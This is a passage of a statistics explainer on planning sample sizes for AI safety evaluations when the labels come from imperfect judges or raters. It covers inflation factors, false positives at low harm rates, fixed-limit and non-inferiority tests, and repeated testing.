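Walter and Irwig apply this to three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. All three reported thickening in 34 men, and none reported it in 1,513. The model estimates that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the readers missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of cases. Comparing each reader with the majority gives lower miss rates of 14.5%, 25% and 15.8%, partly because the majority itself misses cases. The model's estimates are rough because probably fewer than a hundred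 of the men had the condition. The first reader's miss rate, for example, has a standard error of 11 points. Safety evaluators would have the same problem with rare harms.

With fewer raters, the model is generally not identified, meaning that different combinations of error rates and harm rate fit the data equally well. Two raters on one set of outputs provide three free frequencies for five unknowns, so the analyst has to supply two of the values from elsewhere. Two raters can be enough if they label two groups of outputs with different harm rates and have the same error rates on both, because this gives six free frequencies for six unknowns. The outputs of the developer's two models can serve as these groups only if the models' harm rates differ, which is what the test is meant to determine. If the rates are equal, the second group adds no new information.

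A single rater's labels give only one observed proportion, which is not enough to estimate three unknowns (the true rate of harmful outputs and the rater's two error rates). Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos (1999), in *Bayesian sample size determination for estimating binomial parameters*, planned a survey of a parasite infection in which existing evidence about the test's error rates came from only 68 infected and 22 uninfected women. They wanted an interval 10 percentage points wide with 95% coverage on average. About 580 women were enough under one reasonable reading of the existing evidence, but even 2,000 were too few under another that differed by about one woman in each category of result.

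Estimates from three raters still depend on the independence assumption. In the example where every reviewer flags the same 1% of harmless outputs, a latent-class model would treat most of those outputs as harmful and put the harm rate near 4% instead of 3%. It would also overestimate the reviewers' accuracy. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out that exactly three raters provide no spare information for testing the assumption. A fourth rater allows a test, but Walter and Irwig warn that it may have little power. Subtil and colleagues cite work showing that models with different kinds of dependence can fit the same data equally well yet give different error rates.

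### What repeated readings reveal about efficiency

A developer can also ask a reviewer to label the same outputs twice and measure the agreement with Cohen's kappa. Under four conditions, this kappa equals the reviewer's relative efficiency, which is the fraction of the reviewer's sample size that perfect labels would need for the same power. The two rounds of labeling must have the same sensitivity and specificity, and their errors must be independent given the true label. The reviewer must also have the same error rates on both models, and the difference between the models must be small.

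The algebra is short. When both readings flag a share q of the outputs, kappa is (P − q²) / [q(1 − q)], where P is the share flagged both times. If the mistakes are independent, P = p × Se² + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)², and subtracting q² leaves J² × p(1 − p). Therefore

kappa = J² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

This kappa is also the squared correlation between the reviewer's labels and the true ones, which determines the efficiency of a test for small changes. For the reviewer with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, kappa at a 3% harm rate is 0.55, so the test needs about 1.8 times as many outputs as with perfect labels. Since kappa changes with the harm rate, the developer has to measure it at the rate expected in the test.

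Kappa can overstate the true efficiency when a reviewer repeats the same mistakes. If the reviewer flags the same 1% of harmless outputs on every reading, as in the earlier example, kappa rises to 0.76 while the true efficiency stays at 0.55. A language-model judge with fixed settings may return the same label every time, which gives a kappa of 1 however inaccurate the judge is. Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem, since *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats one judge's repeated ratings as correlated. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) finds that one of four closely related papers treats a reliability score as evidence of a judge's capability. It argues that answering questions about the judge itself requires reference labels or varied phrasings.

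### Careless mistakes and disagreement about harm

The calculations so far assume that each output has a true label. But people sometimes disagree because they have different views of what counts as harmful, and more careful labeling will not resolve those disagreements.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists used the same detailed rubric and practised with it together for 90 minutes beforehand. Even so, on each of the eight scales, differences between responses accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's ratings.

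The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the two psychiatrists turned out to be using different rules. The stricter one wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the other was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied their rules consistently, so an average of their scores would represent neither psychiatrist's judgment.

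The evidence about harm itself is less clear. Ratings on the two harm scales were bunched near one end, which lowers this kind of agreement score even when raters differ little. The paper says that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but in its own figures disagreement was slightly higher for responses that reinforce hallucinations. Experts in the same field can agree much more closely on another task. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated how safely chatbots handled suicide risk reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, but when they disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

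Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate the causes of disagreement about 350 chatbot conversations, each labelled by 123 people. They fitted simple rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some people mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although they had been told to judge only the chatbot's response. Better instructions or training could fix this. Others marked a response unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts called such responses safe, but the written policy did not settle the point. The researchers also found differences between age and education groups, but did not claim that group membership caused them.

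A developer can distinguish careless mistakes from differences in how people interpret the definition by having the same people relabel some outputs after a delay. Careless mistakes tend to change between readings, while a person applying their own rule gives the same label again. If individuals agree with themselves but not with each other, the developer should read the disputed outputs and decide what the definition covers before measuring the judge. A majority vote would hide the disagreement, because the reference labels would depend on which views happened to be common among the reviewers. If reasonable people still disagree after the definition is clarified, the developer can calculate the harm rate and the judge's error rates separately under each interpretation.

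## Calculating the sample size for a difference between two models

Suppose the developer has defined harm, checked the judge against careful reference labels and now has to decide how many outputs to collect. The simplest calculation treats the judge's measured error rates as exact and equal for both models. It also assumes that the outputs are independent and that each model gets a separate random sample of prompts. Uncertainty about the error rates usually raises the required number of outputs, and giving both models the same prompts usually lowers it.

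The calculation also covers only the chance variation that remains after the developer has chosen a judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by language models, points out that disagreement between judges adds an error that more outputs cannot reduce.

### The formula with judge errors

The textbook formula compares the true rates p1 and p2. A test that relies on a judge compares the flagged shares q1 and q2 instead. A flag is still a yes-or-no outcome, so each output contributes a variance of q(1 − q), and the expected difference between the flagged shares is J × (p1 − p2). For 80% power, that difference has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, as before. Solving for n gives

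n = (z for significance + z for power)² × [q1(1 − q1) + q2(1 − q2)] / [J² × (p1 − p2)²]

In the running example, the flagged shares are 8.4% and 6.7%. Their variances are 0.0769 and 0.0625, which add to 0.1395, and the squared difference is 0.017², or 0.000289. The squared sum of the z-values is 7.849, so n is 3,787.4 and the developer needs 3,788 outputs per model. With perfect labels, 1,139 per model would be enough.

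The sample has to be 3.3 times as large for two reasons. The judge shrinks the measured difference from 2 points to 1.7, which multiplies the sample by 1/J², or 1.38. Its false flags also raise the sum of the variances from 0.058 to 0.139, which multiplies the sample by 2.40. A developer who accounted only for the shrinkage would collect 1,576 outputs per model and have 44% power.

A sample of only 1,139 outputs per model gives about 34% power. With that sample size, the rate would have to fall from 4% to about 0.5% for the test to detect the change 80% of the time.

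Hársfalvi writes that a study keeps its planned power if the researchers ignore misclassification in both the planning and the analysis, although the results then describe apparent rates. This is true only if the rates used in the plan were also apparent rates.

Even a plan based on apparent rates can give far too small a sample. Suppose the judge flagged 8.4% of the old model's outputs, and the developer wants to detect a halving. Entering 8.4% and 4.2% in the textbook formula gives 522 outputs per model. But this judge flags 5% of harmless outputs, so the expected share flagged cannot fall below 5%, even if the new model produces nothing harmful. With 522 outputs per model, the power to detect a real halving of harm, from 4% to 2%, is about 18%.

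### The inflation factor and the squared correlation

The inflation factor is the sample size needed with the judge divided by the size needed with perfect labels. For small changes, it depends only on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with the true ones.

To see why, give each output a true label of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and a judge label of 1 if the judge flags it and 0 if not. Both labels are 1 for a share p × Se of outputs. The covariance is this share minus the product of the two averages, p × Se − p × q. Since Se − q equals J × (1 − p), the covariance is J × p(1 − p). Squaring it and dividing by the two variances, p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), gives the squared correlation:

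ρ² = J² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

Suppose both models' harm rates are close to p. Apart from the z-values, the formula with judge errors becomes 2q(1 − q) / [J² × (p1 − p2)²], and the formula for perfect labels becomes 2p(1 − p) / (p1 − p2)². Dividing the first by the second gives q(1 − q) / [J² × p(1 − p)], which is 1/ρ².

In the running example, the midpoint of the two harm rates is 3%. At that rate, ρ² is 0.301 and 1/ρ² is 3.32, while the full formula gives 3.33. The approximation remains accurate for much larger changes if the developer uses the midpoint. For rates of 1% and 10% and a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the approximation gives 2.13 and the full formula gives 2.17.

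In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to recommend a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4, and calls a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. ρ² changes with the harm rate, so the same judge can fall on either side of these limits. The judge in the running example reaches 0.4 only when more than about 4.8% of outputs are harmful, and drops below 0.2 when fewer than about 1.7% are.

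Arawjo's limits are for studies that combine judge labels with a smaller set of human labels, so they are only a rough guide for a test that uses the judge alone. In such a test, a ρ² of 0.2 means collecting five times as many outputs. That may be acceptable if outputs and judge labels are cheap and the judge makes the same errors on both models.

### Why false positives matter most when harm is rare

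The variance of the judge's labels has three parts. One comes from the real mixture of harmful and harmless outputs, and the other two from the judge's inconsistency on each kind:

q(1 − q) = J² × p(1 − p) + p × Se(1 − Se) + (1 − p) × Sp(1 − Sp)

Dividing by J² × p(1 − p) turns this into another expression for the inflation factor:

1/ρ² = 1 + [p × Se(1 − Se) + (1 − p) × Sp(1 − Sp)] / [J² × p(1 − p)]

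At a harm rate of 3%, the judge's errors on harmful outputs add 0.0027 to the variance, and its errors on harmless outputs add 0.0461, about 94% of the added variance. The judge's error rate is twice as high on harmful outputs, but there are about 32 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

The imbalance gets worse as the harm rate falls towards zero. If the judge never flags a harmless output, the inflation factor approaches 1/Se. A judge that misses 10% of harmful outputs then requires a sample about 11% larger, and one that misses half requires a sample twice as large, however rare harm becomes. If the judge does flag some harmless outputs, the factor is roughly Sp(1 − Sp) / (J² × p), which grows without limit as p falls.

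If the judge catches every harmful output, the inflation factor is 1 + (1 − Sp) / (Sp × p). A false-positive rate equal to the harm rate therefore roughly doubles the required sample, and a rate ten times the harm rate multiplies it by at least 11.

A developer who can improve only one of the judge's error rates should usually choose the false positive rate. In the running example, raising the specificity from 95% to 99% cuts the required sample from 3,788 outputs per model to 1,748. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 99% cuts it only to 3,198, even though this gives a J of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the improvement in specificity.

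The table gives the number of outputs per model needed to detect a halving of the harm rate. The figures are rounded, and the inflation factor is in brackets.

| Judge | 10% to 5% | 1% to 0.5% | 0.1% to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 432 | 4,670 | 47,100 |
| Se 0.90, Sp 0.95 | 873 (2.0) | 46,200 (9.9) | 4.18 million (89) |
| Se 0.99, Sp 0.95 | 750 (1.7) | 38,200 (8.2) | 3.42 million (73) |
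| Se 0.90, Sp 0.99 | 558 (1.3) | 13,000 (2.8) | 837,000 (18) |
| Se 0.90, Sp 0.999 | 492 (1.1) | 5,960 (1.3) | 130,000 (2.8) |

At a harm rate of 10%, any of these judges would be adequate. At 0.1%, the judge from the running example would have to label more than eight million outputs across the two models. Even that many labels would not make the result trustworthy. The true difference of 0.05 percentage points would appear as 0.0425 points, and the judge could produce a larger difference through false positives alone if it flagged 5.00% of one model's harmless outputs and 5.05% of the other's.

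Edwards and colleagues found the same imbalance in genetic studies that compare people diagnosed with a disease and people without the diagnosis. In an Alzheimer's example with a prevalence of 2%, wrongly diagnosing 1% of healthy people raised the required number of cases from 486 to 921. Missed diagnoses had almost no effect on the required number, but that result doesn't carry over to a comparison of harm rates. Genetic researchers recruit a fixed number of diagnosed patients and draw the comparison group from a much larger healthy population, which the few people with missed diagnoses barely change. A judge that misses harms leaves the developer with fewer harms to count, so the sample has to grow by a factor of at least 1/Se.

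### Simulated sample sizes for known error rates

Hársfalvi and Reiczigel (2024) used simulation to find the sample sizes needed to compare two groups with true rates of 1% and 10%. With perfect labels, the comparison needed 110 people per group, including an allowance for up to 15% dropping out. The table compares the simulated increases in sample size with those from the formula. In every row, sensitivity equals specificity, and both are the same in the two groups.

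| Sensitivity and specificity | Increase in Hársfalvi's simulations | Increase from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 24.5% | 21% |
| 0.98 | 49.1% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 125.5% | 117% |
| 0.90 | 299.1% | 282% |

The formula gives slightly smaller increases throughout, probably mostly because Hársfalvi's test uses a different kind of confidence interval, which behaves differently when one rate is close to zero and the groups are small. A developer who plans to use only about a hundred outputs per model should therefore add a margin.

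Label errors can increase the sample size much more in a test that compares one group with a fixed rate. To show that a rate is below 1% when it is really 0.05%, a one-sided test needs 352 people if the labels are perfect, 1,440 if sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, and 5,437 if both are 95%. To show that a rate is below 50% when it is really 40%, lowering both from 100% to 95% raises the sample size only from 199 to 242.

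These results show that even errors of one or two per cent can affect a plan. They can safely be ignored only when the outcome is common. In one of Hársfalvi's worked examples, comparing rates of 40% and 25%, a hepatitis test with 99.8% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity adds just three patients to groups of 152.

### Choosing a judge or a cut-off by the sample it needs

A medical trial shows how researchers can use the calculation to choose between ways of labelling. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that tested whether prompting doctors leads to more conversations about what seriously ill patients want from their care. The trial enrolled 2,512 patients, and its outcome was whether a patient's records mentioned such a conversation within 30 days. Reading the records would have taken staff an estimated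 2,000 to 3,000 hours, so the researchers trained a language model to identify these mentions.

The researchers expected conversations in the records of 33.5% of patients who received usual care. With perfect labels, the trial would have had 80% power to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. At the cut-off with the highest F1 score, the software had 82.5% sensitivity and 89.2% specificity, and these error rates raised the detectable difference to 7.6 points. By the formula, detecting a 5.4-point difference with the software alone would have required about 4,900 patients. They also ran 10,000 simulated trials for each combination of error rates and difference, and the simulated power agreed closely with the calculated power.

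Nearly all of the loss here came from shrinkage. When about a third of the patients have a positive outcome, false positives hardly change the variance, so a high J usually means that a small sample is enough, but this doesn't hold when the outcome is rare.

The researchers also give the software's sensitivity and specificity for individual notes at three cut-offs. Suppose a developer had to choose between these cut-offs for a safety judge with the same error rates. For each cut-off, the table shows the accuracy and F1 the judge would have on a calibration set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and the sample size needed for two different tests.

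| Cut-off | Se | Sp | J | Accuracy | F1 | n per model, 4% vs 2% | n per model, 40% vs 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70.1% | 98.1% | 0.68 | 84.1% | 0.82 | 3,195 | 642 |
| Middle | 79.9% | 94.5% | 0.74 | 87.2% | 0.86 | 5,055 | 609 |
| Lenient | 89.7% | 88.1% | 0.78 | 88.9% | 0.89 | 7,912 | 614 |

Accuracy, F1 and J are all highest at the lenient cut-off, but detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about two and a half times as many outputs with that cut-off as with the strict one. Although the strict cut-off misses almost a third of harmful outputs, it needs a smaller sample than the judge in the running example. When harm is common, the choice makes little difference, and the middle cut-off needs only a few outputs fewer than the others.

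To choose between judges or cut-offs, the developer can put each one's sensitivity and specificity into the formula, along with the harm rates the test has to distinguish, and choose the one that gives the smallest n. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing by J instead. In one of their examples, they prefer a judge with 25% sensitivity and 97.5% specificity to one with 20% sensitivity and no false positives, because its J is 0.225 rather than 0.20. To distinguish harm rates of 4% and 2%, the test needs 23,828 outputs per model with the judge they prefer and 5,848 with the other. At the 20% harm rate in their example, detecting a small change still takes about a quarter fewer outputs with the judge that has no false positives.

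The better choice between the two safety judges that Collot and colleagues tested on 1,000 outputs also depends on the harm rate. For small changes, the judge with the higher J needs fewer outputs when the harm rate is above about 7%, and the more specific judge needs fewer when the rate is below that.

A strict cut-off can reduce the sample size needed, but the judge then detects mainly the harms that are easiest to recognise. If the new model's harmful outputs are subtler than the old model's, the judge will miss more of them, and the measured rate of harm may fall when the true rate has not. A developer who cares about subtle harms may reasonably choose a more lenient cut-off and use a larger sample.

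The trial's researchers avoided the choice by having people check what the software flagged. They lowered the cut-off until the software found an estimated 92.6% of the patients with a recorded conversation, and staff then removed the false positives. This brought the detectable difference down to 5.7 points, close to the 5.4 points detectable with a full manual reading. Staff read 7,494 short passages in 34 hours, without knowing which patients had been in which group. The method saved less time than this suggests, because the team had already spent 491 hours labelling records to train and check the software. The estimates of the software's error rates came from only 159 patients.

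In the running example, if human reviewers check every flag and make no mistakes, the same approach gives a specificity of 100% and keeps the judge's sensitivity of 90%. The developer then needs 1,269 outputs per model instead of 3,788, and the reviewers read about 190 flagged outputs in total. If the reviewers have 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and make mistakes independently of the judge, the developer needs 1,391 outputs per model and the reviewers read about 210 flagged outputs. Labelling every output by hand would mean reading 2,278 outputs in total, even if the labels were perfect.

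### Why correcting the rates does not restore the power

Correcting the rates and then applying the usual statistical methods does not remove the need for a larger sample, although Gullen and colleagues suggested it would.

The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

corrected rate = (apparent rate + Sp − 1) / J

If the judge's error rates are known and are the same for both models, the correction divides both the difference and its standard error by J, so the corrected and uncorrected tests give the same p-value.

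Suppose the judge flags 96 of 1,139 outputs from the old model and 76 of 1,139 from the new one. The apparent difference is 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 3.9. After correction for the judge's errors, the difference is 2.1 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 4.6. The corrected figure estimates the difference in the rate of harmful outputs, but the p-value is 0.11 with or without the correction.

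The suggestion can seem to work if the investigator follows it literally and treats the corrected rates as though someone had counted true harms. The usual formula then calculates the standard error from p(1 − p), which leaves out the noise from the judge's errors. The standard error is therefore too small, and the test finds differences too easily. In the running example, with 1,139 outputs per model, this raises the apparent power from 34% to about 68%. But if both models have a true harm rate of 4%, the test also finds a difference about 24% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

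Later epidemiologists reached the same conclusion about correction. Greenland and Gustafson (2006), in *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty*, argue that allowing for such errors does not increase certainty that an observed association has the right direction. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* gives an example in which the error rates are uncertain. Ignoring the errors gives an estimated association of 1.01 on the log-odds scale, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.52. Allowing for them raises the estimate to 1.79 but widens the interval, which then runs from 0.67 to 4.44. The lower end, which determines how strongly the data rule out zero, rises only slightly.

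Correction is still worth doing when the developer reports the results, because readers need to know that harm fell by about 2 points, not 1.7. It can also change the outcome of the test when the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Arawjo advises researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores. A test on raw yes-or-no labels is valid when the error rates are known to be equal, but a developer can seldom be sure that they are.

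## Planning a test against a fixed limit, or for no deterioration

With 3,788 outputs per model, the developer in the running example has a good chance of detecting that the harm rate has halved. But a decision to release a model may instead depend on whether its harm rate is below a fixed limit, or no higher than that of the model it replaces.

A test of either claim must start from the assumption that the model is unsafe, and the model passes only if the data contradict that assumption. This reverses the burden of proof in a test for any change, which starts from the assumption that nothing has changed. The 5% significance level is the chance of passing a model that is exactly at the limit, and the power is the chance of passing a model that is safe by a stated amount. The tests are one-sided because only one direction counts as a pass. The calculations below again treat the judge's error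 rates as known.

### Planning for a fixed limit

Suppose a company will release a model only if fewer than 5% of its outputs are harmful. The judge's flags do not measure that rate directly, so the developer first has to convert the limit, L, into the share of outputs the judge would flag in a model exactly at the limit:

apparent limit = (1 − Sp) + J × L

For the judge in the running example, this is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 9.25%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bases its test for certifying language models on this conversion. If J is positive, the true rate is below the true limit exactly when the expected apparent rate is below the apparent limit.

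If the model's true harm rate is 3%, the judge is expected to flag 7.55% of its outputs. To pass, the measured share has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below 9.25%, which is the one-sided 5% requirement. For the model to pass 80% of the time, its expected share has to lie another 0.84 standard errors below that pass mark. The first standard error uses the variance at the apparent limit, L′, and the second uses the variance at the expected rate, q. Solving for n gives

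n = [1.645 × √(L′(1 − L′)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (L′ − q)²

Here the bracket is 0.699 and the gap is 0.017, so the developer needs 1,691 outputs. With perfect labels, 631 would be enough. The model passes if the judge flags at most 136 of the 1,691.

Feng and colleagues give the probability that a safe model fails when the judge's error rates are known, and solving their expression for n leads to the same formula. They correctly use the lower quantile for the z-value in the main text, but their appendix describes it as an upper quantile, which would put the pass mark above the limit.

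The required sample depends heavily on how far below the limit the model really is:

| True harm rate (limit 5%) | Outputs needed, perfect labels | Outputs needed, running judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 253 | 726 |
| 3% | 631 | 1,691 |
| 4% | 2,740 | 6,978 |

A model with a true rate of 4% meets the limit but would pass the test of 1,691 outputs only about 32% of the time, so failing the test doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

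The developer can also report the result as an upper bound on the true rate. If the judge flags 128 of the 1,691 outputs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the apparent rate is 8.7% by the Wilson formula. Hársfalvi cites work showing that the Rogan–Gladen correction can be applied directly to the ends of such an interval. Here the correction gives an estimated harm rate of 3.0% and an upper bound of 4.3%, which is below the limit.

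As in a comparison of two models, false positives cost the most when harm is rare. In one of Hársfalvi's worked examples, an inspector wants to show that fewer than 2% of farms have tuberculosis infections when the true rate is 0.2%. With perfect labels this takes 278 farms. With a rapid test that has 65% sensitivity and 97% specificity, it takes 2,536. The true rate is a tenth of the limit, but the test would be positive on 3.5% of farms, compared with 4.6% at the limit. (Both sample sizes fit a two-sided 5% test, so a one-sided test would need somewhat fewer.)

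When the expected counts are this small, the normal approximation behind the formula becomes unreliable. Adding outputs can also reduce the power, because the number of harmful outputs the test allows must be a whole number. For example, with the same 2% limit and 0.2% true rate, perfect labels, and an exact one-sided 5% test, a sample of 149 outputs gives 74% power, and the test allows no harmful ones. With 235 outputs it still allows none, and the power falls to 62%. With 236 it allows one, and the power rises to 92%. Hársfalvi therefore warns against simply adding 10% to a planned sample to cover losses, and instead looks for a size at which the power stays high even if some observations are missing.

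### Comparing the raw rate with the limit

A developer who skips the conversion and compares the judge's flagged share with 5% will almost never pass the model with 3% harm. That model's expected flagged share is 7.55%, so collecting more outputs makes failure more certain. Even a model that produces no harmful outputs would pass only about 5% of the time, because false positives alone bring its expected flagged share to the 5% limit.

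Taking the flags at face value can also let an unsafe model pass if the judge misses harmful outputs. Suppose the judge never flags a harmless output but misses half of the harmful ones. If 6% of a model's outputs are harmful, the judge is expected to flag only 3%. A developer who planned a test of 631 outputs assuming 3% harm, and who took the flags at face value, would pass this model 80% of the time, although its true rate of harm is above the limit.

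That judge is still useful despite the harms it misses. Its apparent limit is 2.5%, and testing a model with a 3% harm rate against this converted limit takes 1,290 outputs, fewer than with the judge in the running example.

Conversion makes the result depend closely on the judge's specificity. An error in the assumed false-positive rate largely cancels when comparing two models with the same rate, but not when testing one model against a fixed limit. If the developer believes the specificity is 95% when it is really 96%, a model with exactly 5% harm passes the test of 1,691 outputs about 38% of the time instead of 5%. If the specificity is really 94%, the safe model with 3% harm passes only 26% of the time instead of 80%. When Feng and colleagues compared methods on toxic comments and chatbot answers, no method that had to estimate the judge's error rates matched the test that used the true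 rates. Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates takes a further calculation, which depends on the size of the calibration set.

### Planning a test for no deterioration

No finite test can show that two harm rates are exactly equal, so a developer who wants to claim that a new model is no worse has to choose a non-inferiority margin, M, the largest increase in harm rate they would tolerate. The test starts by assuming that the new model's harm rate is higher by M or more, and passes the model only if the data rule that out.

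*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on something practical, such as a contract or a known noise level. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studied whether the software wrapped around a model changes its scores on safety benchmarks, used a margin of 2 percentage points as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision. It also notes that 2 points means something different when the starting rate is 98% than when it is 70%. This matters more for harm rates, because a rise from 3% to 5% would be within that margin but would mean two-thirds more harmful outputs.

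Suppose the developer tolerates a worsening of 1 point and expects both models to have a harm rate of 3%. With the running judge, a true worsening of 1 point appears as 0.85 points, so the margin for the apparent rates has to be J × M. The sample size is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2q(1 − q) / (J × M)²

With q at 7.55%, this gives 11,946 outputs per model, compared with 3,599 if the labels were perfect. The judge would flag about 900 outputs from each model, and the new model would pass only if it had at most about 34 more flags than the old one.

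The 80% power applies only if the two models are equally safe. If the new model is slightly better, at 2.5%, about 5,200 outputs per model are enough. If it is slightly worse, at 3.5%, it is still within the margin, but the developer would need about 49,000 outputs per model to show that.

The developer can test this by checking whether the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the apparent difference, new minus old, is below 0.85 points. The guide for engineers uses a 95% interval instead, which halves the chance of passing a model exactly at the margin and raises the required sample size to 15,166 per model.

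If a developer tests the apparent difference against a full point without shrinking the margin, the test allows a true worsening of up to M/J, or 1.18 points. The planned sample would then be only 8,631 outputs per model, and a model that is a full point worse would pass about 10% of the time instead of 5%. With 100,000 outputs per model, it would pass about 34% of the time, because a larger sample makes it easier to show that an apparent worsening of 0.85 points is less than 1 point. With a weak judge whose J is 0.5, the unadjusted margin allows a true worsening of up to 2 points.

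A correct margin can still be too generous if the developer compares each release only with the previous one. Ten successive models that each add 0.3 percentage points of harm would double the rate from 3% to 6%, and the first of them would pass the 11,946-output test a little over half the time. The developer can prevent small increases from accumulating unnoticed by comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one, or by also testing it against a fixed limit.

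### When judge errors make a bad model easier to pass

Judge errors make models look more alike, but this doesn't always help a developer who wants to show that two models are equally safe. Kim and Goldberg (2001), in *The effects of outcome misclassification and measurement error*, studied clinical trials designed to show that treatments are equivalent. They found that even when the errors are the same in both groups, their effect depends on the type of outcome, how the researchers define equivalence, the error rates and the assumed true difference.

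In the running example, suppose the developer collects the 3,599 outputs per model that perfect labels would require, and uses the judge without adjusting the 1-point margin. Shrinkage helps a worse model pass, so a model that is one point worse passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%. But the noise from false positives makes it harder for any model to pass, so a new model that is as safe as the old one passes only 48% of the time instead of 80%.

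The danger is much greater if the margin is a ratio. In *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, Grint, White and colleagues (2026) simulated trials in which a new tuberculosis vaccine counts as non-inferior if its infection risk is less than 1.25 times the risk with the existing vaccine. They set the new vaccine's true risk at exactly 1.25 times the existing one's, so the new vaccine should pass in only 2.5% of trials. The table shows how often it passed when the infection test made mistakes.

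| Infection test | 2% risk with old vaccine | 5% risk | 8% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Se 95%, Sp 100% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Se 95%, Sp 98% | 51.6% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| Se 95%, Sp 95% | 96.8% | 53.2% | 27.8% |

False positives cause nearly all of the distortion. If the true risks are 2% and 2.5%, and sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the apparent risks are 6.8% and about 7.3%. The new vaccine then looks about 7% worse when it is 25% worse. Grint and colleagues concede that this may not seem surprising, since the trials compare apparent risks with a margin meant for true ones, but they advise against non-inferiority trials with infection as the outcome until a more specific test exists.

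Classification errors multiply the absolute difference between the risks by J, so their description of that difference as unaffected by false positives is only approximately true. For their 2% scenario with both error rates at 5%, a test with an absolute margin of half a percentage point would pass the worse vaccine in about 4% of trials, by the normal approximation, but the errors would cut the power from about 89% to 43%. Judge errors mostly stop good models from passing when the margin is absolute, whereas they mostly let bad models through when it is a ratio.

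A developer who wants to use a ratio of true harm rates has to convert it to a ratio of apparent rates. If the old model's true harm rate is 3% and the developer will tolerate an increase of a quarter, to 3.75%, the apparent rates under the judge in the running example are 7.55% and 8.19%, so the ratio to test against is 1.08. Testing the apparent rates against 1.25 would allow the true rate to rise to 5.2%, an increase of nearly three-quarters. Converting a ratio also requires an estimate of the old model's true harm rate, whereas converting an absolute margin does not.

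### Repeating the test until a model passes

When a model fails, the developer may retrain it and test again. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated this with candidates that were all slightly too bad to release, each with a shortfall of 0.0205 against a tolerance of 0.02. When 100 candidates each took an ordinary 5% test, at least one passed in 97.5% of simulations. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulation treats the candidates' scores as independent, but scores for versions of one model would usually be correlated.

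The sample-size plan must also include this correction. For the 5% limit and a model with a 3% harm rate, correcting for 20 candidates raises the required sample from 1,691 to 3,712 outputs per candidate. The developer could instead use separate data to choose the most promising candidate and run the formal test only on that one.

Checking a single model's results repeatedly as the labels come in causes a similar problem. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often the developer checks the results. In its main experiment, the method detected 651 of 660 deliberate deteriorations of at least 2% within 5,000 data points, and raised no false alarms on 2,406 updates that were no worse. The intervals were less reliable when the mix of data changed during the test, missing the true value in up to 15.9% of runs.

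### Reading a non-significant result

Developers sometimes report that an ordinary test found "no significant change", without setting a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that cheaper, compressed models perform almost as well as the originals. It rejects "no significant change" as evidence for such claims, because a small enough evaluation cannot detect any change.

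A weak judge, like a small sample, makes a test more likely to miss a real change. Suppose the harm rate doubles from 3% to 6% and the developer labels 1,000 outputs from each model. A two-sided test at the 5% level misses the change about 10% of the time with perfect labels, 48% with the judge from the running example, 82% with a judge that has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 95% with a judge that labels by coin flip.

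A developer who treats a non-significant result as evidence of safety is therefore more likely to get a reassuring result with a worse judge. A properly converted non-inferiority test removes this advantage, because the margin for the apparent rates shrinks as J falls. For the coin-flip judge the margin is zero, so no sample size gives the test useful power.

A significant result can be equally misleading, because the difference may be small. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, one way of wrapping the models changed their scores by a statistically significant amount, but reliably by less than 2 points. On individual benchmarks, only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence within that margin.

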